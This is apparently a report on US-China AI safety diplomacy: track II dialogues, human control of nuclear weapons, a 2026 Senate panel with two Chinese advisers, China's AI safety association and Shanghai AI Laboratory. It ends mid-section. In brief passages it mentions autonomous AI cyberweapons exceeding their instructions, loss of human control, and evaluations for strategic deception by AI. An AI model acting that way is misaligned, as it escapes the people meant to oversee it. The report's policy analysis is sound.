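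The official talks in Geneva are another possible route. Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called them "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists delegates from foreign affairs, science, industry and commerce departments, among others, but none from either side's defence ministry. The talks therefore seem unlikely to have settled a question about nuclear command, though officials could still have settled it privately over the following six months.

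An anonymous participant in the Thailand series said that without track II, AI would probably not have been among the seven topics Biden and Xi agreed on at their November 2023 summit, because officials needed help to become comfortable with so complicated a subject. The claim is plausible, but the participant has an interest in making it. Sun, writing in Xiao and colleagues' report, recounts the Lima agreement without crediting the dialogue for it, and describes track II as a supplementary channel that can "eventually support official talks".

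A dated summary report recommending the pledge, together with an official's account of using it, would be good evidence of influence. Such evidence may never appear, because an official who can deny using an idea leaves little trace of having used it. Edelman considers governments' "total deniability" about the results an advantage of track II. The available evidence shows that the teams anticipated the Lima statement and had a way of passing the idea on. The documented influence went from the presidents to the dialogue, whose thirteenth round took their agreement as its starting point.

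The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems and data analysis that a president would rely on when making it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the agreement an important point of convergence but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

### The September 2026 proposals

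In September 2026, shortly before Xi was due in Washington, a member of each team published proposals for going further. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A system that attacked by itself might be malfunctioning, exceeding its instructions or under a hacker's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell.

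Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for incidents involving AI. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation.

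Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which CISS had said two years earlier was not an official term. Without one, both governments could promise human control and mean different things by it. Sun had raised the same problem in his response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He wrote that in many systems supposedly under human control, the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

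Chinese officials might not answer the hotline in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military crisis line because they refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over in minutes. Xiao has suggested starting more modestly, with designated contact points in the relevant agencies, but their staff would also need permission to answer.

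Participants in the dialogue have long been concerned about attacks on nuclear command systems. In the same Brookings publication, Kahl had already suggested adding to the Lima agreement a mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. The 2026 proposals therefore build on earlier ideas from within the dialogue. There is no sign that either government dictated them, and neither had publicly endorsed them when Reuters reported on them.

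Jiang's writing for Chinese readers includes advice that is missing from Reuters' account of his proposals. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on American military AI and strategic stability, Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons to preserve its military dominance. They urge China to greatly improve its ability to use AI in warfare, and also to promote global rules and look for common ground with the United States. The article was part of a project under Shanghai's official social science programme.

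An American reading only the 2026 proposals would miss the call for a stronger Chinese military. But Jiang also argued for rules and cooperation in Chinese, to a domestic audience, so that argument was not meant only for foreigners. Many security experts, including Americans who have worked for the Pentagon, want both stronger forces and limits on their use.

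## Xue Lan and Zeng Yi: government advisers on a US Senate panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, two Chinese signatories of IDAIS statements, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, spoke publicly at the US Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had invited them to discuss whether AI threatens human survival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others objected beforehand. Outsiders depend on the organisers' summaries of the private Brookings–CISS rounds, but this event has a full transcript, so readers can compare the critics' charges with what the two men said.

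Sanders convened the event as a public discussion, not a committee hearing. It lasted about 75 minutes, and Xue and Zeng joined by video at 7 a.m. the next day, China time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

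A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules on AI. Many critics of the guest list also opposed the bill.

### What Xue and Zeng said

Sanders asked whether the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. None of the speakers he asked thought so, and Tegmark and Krueger both put the risk higher. Zeng gave no figure, but said that nobody had the scientific evidence or a practical method to keep superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from causing a catastrophe. He also said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement on stopping superintelligence, apparently the one that Zhipu's chief executive signed in October 2025. The transcript is in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese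 AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, published by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs.

Zeng thought people could lose control of AI by handing decisions over to it or by failing to recognise when and how to step in. With early language models, a person decided whether to use the output. Newer systems process information so fast that people may not spot a danger in time.

He added that perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible, citing the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. This overstates their results, which imply that no general method can settle every question about every program. Engineers can still prove particular properties of a particular system. Zeng's conclusion that developers should make AI as safe as they can before making it more powerful does not depend on those results.

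Zeng disagreed with Krueger about the long term. His institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a counterpart to each in human behaviour, so he called AI "a mirror". He thought a superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic" if people first became kinder, including to animals. He said he opposed the way developers currently design powerful AI, but not powerful AI itself. Much of this is eccentric, and a ministry seems unlikely to have drafted it.

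Xue, who studies public policy, spoke mainly about institutions. He called international efforts fragmented and gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than regulation, and geopolitics keeps the leading AI countries from working together. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a US-China AI race and described a global race to build the best safe and reliable model. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted that he acknowledged the rivalry between the two countries but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation. He suggested joint work on safety standards and technical protocols, and help for countries without access to advanced AI.

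Sanders also asked Xue how China regulates AI. Xue said officials issue imperfect rules quickly and revise them later, work with companies to identify risks, and save heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. He listed laws on data and cybersecurity, measures on generative AI, and voluntary commitments he had helped organise among Chinese companies in 2025. He admitted the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there" but did not name any.

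Xue described new rules as a way to make online information accurate and true. He did not mention political censorship, and Sanders did not ask about it. Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) points out that Chinese regulations require AI models to pass an ideological review and to censor material that challenges the Party. Xue's omission is better evidence of limits on what he will say than anything in his warnings about risk.

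Neither Chinese speaker mentioned American data centres, Sanders's bill, US export controls or the PLA.

### Their state posts

Both men advise the Chinese government, and their own institutions say so.

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Member, New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, Ministry of Science and Technology | Appointed 15 November 2017 |
| Xue Lan | Chair, national expert committee on AI governance | In post by October 2022 |
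| Xue Lan | Counsellor of the State Council | In post by October 2022; listed again in 2026 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | In post in April 2025 |
| Zeng Yi | Member, national expert committee on AI governance | Since 2019 |
| Zeng Yi | Board member, AI committee of the national committee on science and technology ethics | Since 2020 |
| Zeng Yi | Chair, AI ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Since 2021 |
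| Zeng Yi | Founding dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | In post by April 2025 |

Xue's 2017 appointment comes from Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The October 2022 entries come from his biography at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, where he is dean. *Professor Lan Xue*, a 2026 conference biography from the University of Hong Kong, still lists him as a counsellor. Most of Zeng's dates come from *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of his posts on the website of BrainCog, his brain-inspired AI project. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government site, also lists him as director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment.

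The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the governance committee on which both men sit. In June 2019 the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI", according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Xue told the panel that the committee had started with general principles, before China passed more specific laws and rules.

Both also hold foreign and international posts. Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and moved to Tsinghua in 1996. He is a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings and an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon. In 2025 the United Nations reappointed him to its committee of experts on public administration for four years "in his personal capacity", according to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*. Zeng has advised the UN, UNESCO and the World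 Health Organization and sits on an advisory council at Oxford.

These posts reflect both men's international standing but do not make them independent of Beijing. Xue serves on that committee "in his personal capacity", so he does not represent China there, but he could still face consequences at home for criticising his government.

### Advisers or officials

Fox News called Xue and Zeng "officials" in its report on the event. The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, a hostile commentary, called them officials of "a hostile authoritarian power". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, called them "officials tied to the Chinese government" and, elsewhere, "government affiliates".

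All the state posts in the table are advisory or academic. An adviser offers opinions that officials are free to ignore, while an official can make or carry out government decisions and may speak for the government. Xue's advisory title, counsellor (*guowuyuan canshi*), is easy to confuse with state councillor, a cabinet rank just below vice premier, but the Chinese titles are different.

The influence of this advice is harder to establish. The 2017 committee had 27 members, mostly academics and researchers. Murphy found Chinese media reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, its launch and a conference in February 2019. Members may have advised ministries privately, but there is no public evidence that the committee was powerful.

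Fox News, however, cites a TIME interview in which Zeng said he was "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees (the passage gets his name wrong, but the context points to him). Fox also cites TIME as reporting that Xue helped establish a national AI safety body, apparently CnAISDA. The critics are therefore right that both men are close to the government, but "official" is the wrong word. On the scale of ties, they belong at the level of government advisory posts.

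Sanders introduced Zeng as a member of the governance committee and Xue as its chair and a Brookings fellow, but did not mention that Xue was a counsellor of the State Council. He should have, because that is the closest documented tie between either speaker and the Chinese leadership.

Later in the discussion, Zeng said scientists needed "a very independent role" so they could tell the world the truth. He correctly noted that all four speakers came from science or science policy, but a professor who also sits on several state committees is not completely independent.

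### The state-media charge

In its report of 18 May 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute argued that foreign state media, foreign billionaires and a network of left-wing American non-profits were working against American AI, mainly by opposing data centres. It called the Sanders panel the "culmination" of this campaign and described Xue and Zeng as "veteran PRC state-media voices".

The institute has evidence that both men appear in state media. Zeng wrote an opinion article for the newspaper China Daily in November 2022, and the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed him at length in May 2025. Global Times, another state newspaper, has published him or reported on his views at least four times since 2023. CGTN interviewed Xue in February 2025, and China Daily and Global Times featured him at least six times in 2024 and 2025.

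The institute did not compare Xue and Zeng with other Chinese academics of similar standing, so its figures do not show whether the two appear unusually often in China's main English-language outlets. The Party-state controls these outlets, and they would naturally turn to the country's best-known experts on AI governance.

In his 2022 article, Zeng opposed "exclusive groups" and called for a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. In that article, at least, he repeated official language for a foreign audience. Readers have good reason to check whether his arguments about AI governance add anything to the government's own.

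The institute's case about Xue has several errors. It placed his CGTN interview of 20 February 2025 "less than three months" before the Sanders panel, and elsewhere two months before it, but the gap was fourteen months. The mistake makes the interview look like preparation for the panel, although Xue gave it more than a year before Sanders introduced his bill.

The institute also said that Xue had called American technology embargoes "counterproductive." Earlier in the report, it had quoted that word from CGTN's summary of the interview and made clear that the wording was the broadcaster's. The summary may reflect Xue's opinion accurately, but the report does not quote him saying so.

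It then claimed that Xue repeated his position on export controls when he spoke at the Capitol, but the transcript contains no such remark. This is the most serious error because the claim is the report's main link between his state-media work and what he told an American audience.

The institute accused both men of following the state-media line on the debates that Sanders's bill addresses, but none of the articles and interviews it describes for either man is about data centres. It found CGTN and China Daily items blaming American data centres for higher electricity prices, but did not connect Xue or Zeng with them. It also produced no evidence that the non-profits or billionaires had arranged the panel or suggested its speakers. It left open in its conclusion whether the three alleged sources of influence coordinate at all, which is difficult to reconcile with calling the panel their culmination.

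Domino Theory, an online magazine, criticised the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation. It also cited the China technology scholar Samm Sacks, who thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments that already existed in the United States. Some Americans worry about data centres because of their electricity bills, independently of CGTN's coverage.

### Military ties

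The critics said much less about the army. Only Stoll, in The Daily Wire, raised it, and only in connection with Xue's employer, Tsinghua. Bessent, Andreessen, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute and Representative Pat Harrigan did not accuse either speaker of military work in the remarks that the press quoted. The Bitcoin Policy Institute offered no evidence of such work. Its report on the two men covered their posts and media appearances and did not describe any search of research papers, grants or patents.

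Zeng was the founding director of BAAI's AI ethics centre, according to *Yi Zeng*, an undated Carnegie Council biography. The US government accuses BAAI of defence work, but the Entity List rule did not mention the centre, and Zeng may have left before BAAI was listed. The Singapore biography, from a month after the listing, does not mention BAAI.

The Paris Peace Forum's biography *Zeng Yi* also lists Zeng as the founding director of a "Defense AI and Arms Control Network". The name suggests military contacts, and a network that studies how to limit military AI could reasonably include defence experts. The biography does not name the network's members or funders, so it does not show whether the PLA takes part.

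A proper check for military ties matters more for Zeng than for Xue, because Zeng does technical research as well as policy work. It would cover the grants and co-authors on his brain-inspired AI papers, and any PLA contracts with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the laboratory he directs. The critics cited none of these records. They gave no evidence that Zeng or his institute works for the PLA, but their case does not rule it out.

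### Objections to inviting them at all

Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to asking Venezuela's late president Hugo Chávez for economic advice. This objection did not depend on Xue's and Zeng's government ties, and would also apply to a Canadian scientist or to a Chinese one with no state post. Bessent also argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

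Sobolik was more sympathetic to Sanders. He told Fox News that he respected the senator's concerns about AI, though he thought them overstated. But he said Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. He treated a conversation with two professors as a partnership with the Party. Their advisory posts make this less far-fetched, but he did not show that either man took part on the Party's behalf.

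Harrigan complained about unequal treatment. He wrote that Sanders was offering China "a seat at the table" even though Tsinghua had direct ties to the Party and Beijing had just blocked the American company Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion. The Manus decision is a reason for American officials to bargain hard over technology and investment, but it has little bearing on Xue and Zeng, since Harrigan did not claim that either was involved. They also had no vote on American policy, and Sanders had introduced his bill before they spoke.

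Sanders answered the critics on the day of the event, telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones, as quoted in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He added that competition between the countries did not rule out cooperation on safety.

This reply is effective against people who object to all contact with China, but weaker against those who doubt the guests' independence. Viewers know that Xi represents China, but they could mistake a State Council counsellor for an ordinary professor. Sanders could have addressed that concern by listing all of Xue's main posts.

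Bessent himself was soon discussing AI with Chinese officials. On 14 May he said the delegations at the Beijing summit were working on guardrails and a protocol to stop non-state actors from misusing the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. In October he said the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

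Bessent can hold both positions, because a government that negotiates with a rival chooses its own terms and may not want the rival's advisers speaking to Congress about domestic regulation. But his later talks show that he did not think Americans should refuse to discuss AI safety with China. The talks also overlap with Xue's proposal for limited cooperation despite the wider rivalry.

Sanders followed up with a private briefing for senators, scheduled for 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists as speakers Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. None of them came from China. The criticism in April may have influenced the choice of speakers, but the briefing dealt with recent dangers from AI, and Sanders had plenty of American experts to call on.

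### The critics' own interests

Several critics have money or careers at stake in the dispute over AI regulation. Andreessen, who called China's involvement in the panel "concerning", runs a venture capital firm that backs the political fund Leading the Future. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also back the fund, according to NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. Lonsdale separately accused China of being "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

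The fund supports a group called Build American AI, whose director, Nathan Leamer, wrote that Sanders had let in two members of "CCP-controlled organizations". Domino Theory cites a Wired report that the group pays influencers to promote AI and stir up fear of China. Investors in AI could lose money if Congress restricted data centres, so they have a financial reason to link the restrictions to Beijing.

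Sam Lyman, who wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, used to be Bessent's chief speechwriter. Before that he was public policy director at Riot Platforms, which the institute describes as a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. Bessent was publicly attacking the panel, and a moratorium on data centres could hurt companies like Riot. The institute discloses both jobs in Lyman's biography at the end of the report. None of the accounts of this funding mentions Sobolik or Harrigan.

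NonZero compares the attacks to McCarthyism, the 1950s hunt for supposed communists in American public life, but concedes that Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired for their ideology. The comparison has some merit when critics imply that an American who talks to Chinese scientists is disloyal, but less when they simply describe Xue's government posts, which are real and relevant.

If Andreessen or Xue has a stake in a claim, that is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false. The dates in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report are wrong regardless of who wrote it. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, even though some of the critics who point this out have invested in AI.

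### How far they followed Chinese policy

Some of what Xue and Zeng said at the Capitol matched official Chinese positions closely. On two subjects they departed from them.

| Subject | Xue and Zeng on the panel | Official position or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Zeng said people should not leave decisions about their use to AI | Xi affirmed human control with Biden in November 2024 |
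| Poorer countries | Xue wanted the two powers to help them build up their use of AI | China proposed a UN resolution on this in 2024 |
| Domestic regulation | Xue defended a balance between innovation and safety | The balance he described is government policy |
| An AI race | Xue rejected the idea of a US–China race | China aims to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| Superintelligence | Zeng wanted to stop it until scientists could make it safe, and said Xue had backed the same statement | Xue mentioned no ban or pause in his account of Chinese regulation |

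A speaker can agree with the government's position without following instructions. Zeng said he had raised the danger of AI control over nuclear weapons at the UN Security Council in 2023, more than a year before Xi and Biden's statement, and many Western scientists hold the same view. Xue's account of domestic regulation is different because he had helped shape the policies he was explaining and had an interest in presenting them well.

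Xue's rejection of an AI race is the remark that most deserves scepticism. The Bitcoin Policy Institute quotes Xi in 2018 describing AI as a way for China "to gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". The 2030 target comes from a 2017 national plan, and Xue joined the advisory committee at the meeting that launched it. One member, Min Wanli, said the committee's job was to guide the government on AI, particularly on developing the Chinese industry. Xue has therefore advised on an effort to put China ahead.

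Xue did acknowledge the geopolitical rivalry, and he told the panel that companies from other countries might still overtake the leaders. But he did not mention that the Chinese leadership describes AI as a contest for the initiative.

Xue and Zeng went further on superintelligence than the policies that Xue described. A ban on superintelligence would bind both Chinese and American developers, so it does not fit the accusation that the two men wanted to slow only the United States. Sanders's data centre bill, which would restrict building only in the United States, fits the accusation better, but neither man endorsed it on the panel.

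Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the account that Xue's institute published a week later, devotes a full paragraph to Xue's description of Chinese regulation. It praises the "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars and omits Zeng's disagreement with Krueger. It also does not mention that Zeng had called for a halt to superintelligence or that, by Zeng's account, Xue had backed one too.

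## Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's AI safety association

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who appeared at the Capitol as individual scientists, are also among the experts listed on the website of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A foreign government looking for a Chinese partner on AI safety is likely to encounter this network first. Its eight members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the July 2025 IDAIS meeting. The laboratory's name is very similar to that of another institute, which has documented police and defence ties.

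### A launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua organised it, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's official delegation to the summit. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, calls the delegation low-key and says research institutions founded the network.

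Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, the international network of such institutes that CnAISDA wanted to join first met in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China's lack of an institute was at least part of the reason it was not a member.

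Several Chinese groups wanted to become the country's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea's public debut to BAAI's conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by Max Tegmark. Rival institutions then opened in Beijing and Shanghai. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a body with almost the same name as the eventual CnAISDA. That month, a website also appeared under CnAISDA's exact Chinese name with a different English translation. DigiChina found no people or organisations named on it.

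### Members, leaders and resources

*AI Safety in China #19* sorts the founding members into three groups:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Government-affiliated think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

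At least four of the eight have documented defence ties or have been accused of them by the United States. Tsinghua and Peking University have agreements with the defence industry agency, and BAAI is on the US Entity List. CCID, the least known abroad, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association. By its own description, it provides testing services to the military industry and helps turn military-civilian innovations into products.

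Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it has little connection with AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industrial development in a group otherwise focused on safety. Neither role would involve military work, but a foreign institute that joined a CnAISDA project could still end up working with a body that serves arms makers.

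The network had no announced director when it launched. Its website named ten experts without giving their roles, including Xue, Zeng, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying, who has done most to publicise the network, was not on the site. The site gave Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, whereas Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. In October 2025 the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers that it still had none of these resources and no Chinese-language site. The lack of a Chinese site suggests that CnAISDA was not meant to supervise Chinese developers.

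The English name puts "safety" before "development", but the Chinese name reverses the order, and the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Singer and colleagues think the English order may be meant to appeal to foreigners. They consider growth the leadership's more immediate priority, and the Chinese order fits that emphasis.

### An arm of the state or a network of experts

CnAISDA claims to represent China, and the government has not objected. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and according to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since publicly confirmed that support. However, DigiChina found no clear sign in February 2025 that CnAISDA was a formal government office. Some of its eight members come under government ministries and the state supervises all of them, but the state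 also supervises Chinese institutions that have nothing to do with diplomacy.

CnAISDA's history suggests that experts sought state approval for something they already wanted. Several institutions competed for the role, and the final design let the government avoid choosing a winner. Singer and colleagues attribute the result to years of work by well-connected academics who were worried about catastrophic risks. They think the government agreed mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. Their account draws on dozens of interviews, and any interviewees who helped build CnAISDA had reason to emphasize their own initiative over official instructions. Still, if a ministry had created CnAISDA as its own agency, it would probably have given it a director and funding.

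CnAISDA is a network of experts and a state-approved channel. Its experts can speak abroad with some official standing, and the government is represented at meetings without placing Chinese developers under a new regulator. If the government withdrew its support, the members would keep their own staff and laboratories, but the network could no longer plausibly claim to represent China.

### What the network has done since

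At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA ran several panels with foreign experts. It also reissued a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024 through an industry alliance. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed the December version but was absent from the new one. The December commitments closely resembled those that Zhipu AI had signed in Seoul. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the Seoul commitments around the time of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025.

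On 18 July 2026 the network organised a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on AI safety and critical infrastructure, with CISS among the co-hosts. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and elsewhere, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a way of grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

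The Institute for AI International Governance's account of that meeting, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), says CnAISDA will deepen its exchanges with foreign institutes while "representing China". It does not mention any CnAISDA staff, and all the speakers it names work for Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA's members may be doing more technical work than in 2025, but they seem to be doing it on their own behalf rather than the association's.

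### What a foreign institute would be dealing with

A foreign safety institute can use CnAISDA to reach most of China's leading experts at once, and can expect officials to hear about the conversation. But it is unlikely to find anyone there who can commit the government or make a Chinese company hand over a model for testing.

In practice, any joint technical work would be with a member, so the foreign institute would need to check that member's ties. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), an IAPS paper published before the network launched, recommended CAICT for work on evaluations and Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. It also recommended BAAI for international cooperation, five months before the United States put BAAI on the Entity List.

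The listing applies to BAAI but not to CnAISDA or its other members, so an American evaluator could discuss standards with a Tsinghua professor without dealing with BAAI. But if the evaluator put controlled software in a folder shared by all members, BAAI would have access to it. A foreign partner can reduce that risk by signing agreements with individual members instead of the whole network.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

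*Profile*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the laboratory as state-backed and well resourced. The laboratory belongs to the same class of new research institutions as BAAI. The profile does not name its founders or funders, and "state-backed" could mean anything from a city grant to full government funding. Either would place the laboratory at the lowest level on the scale of ties.

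Zhou Bowen has led the Shanghai AI Laboratory since July 2024. He was previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then directed AI research at the Chinese retailer JD.com. In a speech at the World AI Conference that month, he called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety, which he described as a global public good. He also supports building artificial general intelligence, which he compared to nuclear fusion. In September 2024 he presented the laboratory's safety work at the IDAIS meeting in Venice, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service. The laboratory calls its approach the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line on a graph that would show safety and capability rising together.

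The laboratory's researchers have published tests of whether language models follow human values, withstand attacks and refuse to help build weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, together with an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models. The evaluation covered dangers that Chinese researchers had largely neglected, such as strategic deception by AI systems. It used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the risks tested and the methods used as increasingly similar to those in British and American evaluations.

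Shanghai AI Laboratory published a safety framework even though it had not signed the Seoul commitments, while Zhipu AI had promised one and missed its deadline. MERICS cites Concordia AI for the judgement that the laboratory is leading technical safety research, but that praise deserves somewhat less weight because Concordia later became the laboratory's co-author. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of safety evaluations by CnAISDA's members, including this laboratory, is sometimes unclear.

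The laboratory's foreign contacts have also grown. IAPS found few examples of its international work in 2024. By July 2026, two of the laboratory's researchers, Xu Jia and Shao Jing, had contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), as had staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute.

The nearest documented link to the police is a vice-chair of Zhou's standards group who comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, though serving on a committee with a police researcher is not police work. Neither MERICS nor AI Frontiers reports any police or military projects at the laboratory, but both were writing about its safety research and had little reason to look for them. Procurement notices and author affiliations on the laboratory's computer vision papers would be better places to look.

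### The July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai

The laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both members of CnAISDA, were the local partners for the IDAIS meeting that warned of deceptive AI. Yao, who heads Qi Zhi, convened the dialogue and is one of CnAISDA's named experts. A foreign visitor to Shanghai that month could have met him as an independent scientist at one event and as a representative of China at another.

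Counting the organisations involved can overstate the breadth of Chinese support for AI safety, because a statement from IDAIS, a panel run by CnAISDA and a report from Qi Zhi may all reflect the views of the same small group at Tsinghua. Shanghai AI Laboratory adds more breadth, because it has its own researchers and had tested models for some of the dangers that the Shanghai statement described. It also develops advanced models, so the mandatory evaluations and red lines that the signatories wanted would apply to the host.

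The participants signed the statement as scientists, and the host's official connections do not make it a government document or show that officials drafted or approved it.

### The Strategy Risks study

On 8 December 2025, Strategy Risks, a company that sells research on China-related risks, published the study "Shared Labs, Shared Harm". The Human Rights Foundation, an American group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for it. The study looked at two institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), neither of which is a member of CnAISDA.

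The researchers searched tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). They looked for papers with foreign co-authors and noted the funders named in the acknowledgements. They also examined public statements by about 30 centres for AI ethics.

NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that SAIRI and Zhejiang Lab published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with co-authors abroad. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the press release for the study, calls these co-authors "overseas", which could include Japan or Singapore, though some news reports call them all Western. The press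 release counts only dozens of papers by SAIRI with major American institutions, so Zhejiang Lab may account for most of the total.

American public money supported some of this research. The papers in the study acknowledged the US National Science Foundation 106 times, including 13 times in SAIRI's papers. The grants went to the Western researchers, so the Chinese institutions did not face the checks that a direct recipient would. In Britain, the University of Bath named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner in a $13 million publicly funded programme. According to the study, the programme worked on gait recognition, which can identify people by how they walk.

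### The evidence on surveillance and defence

The study's best evidence concerns who runs the institutions and who works with them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded SAIRI in 2018. Lu Jun, a senior scientist at the state defence electronics group CETC, has directed it since 2020. CETC built the policing system that flags people for detention in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained more than a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The US government has sanctioned CETC.

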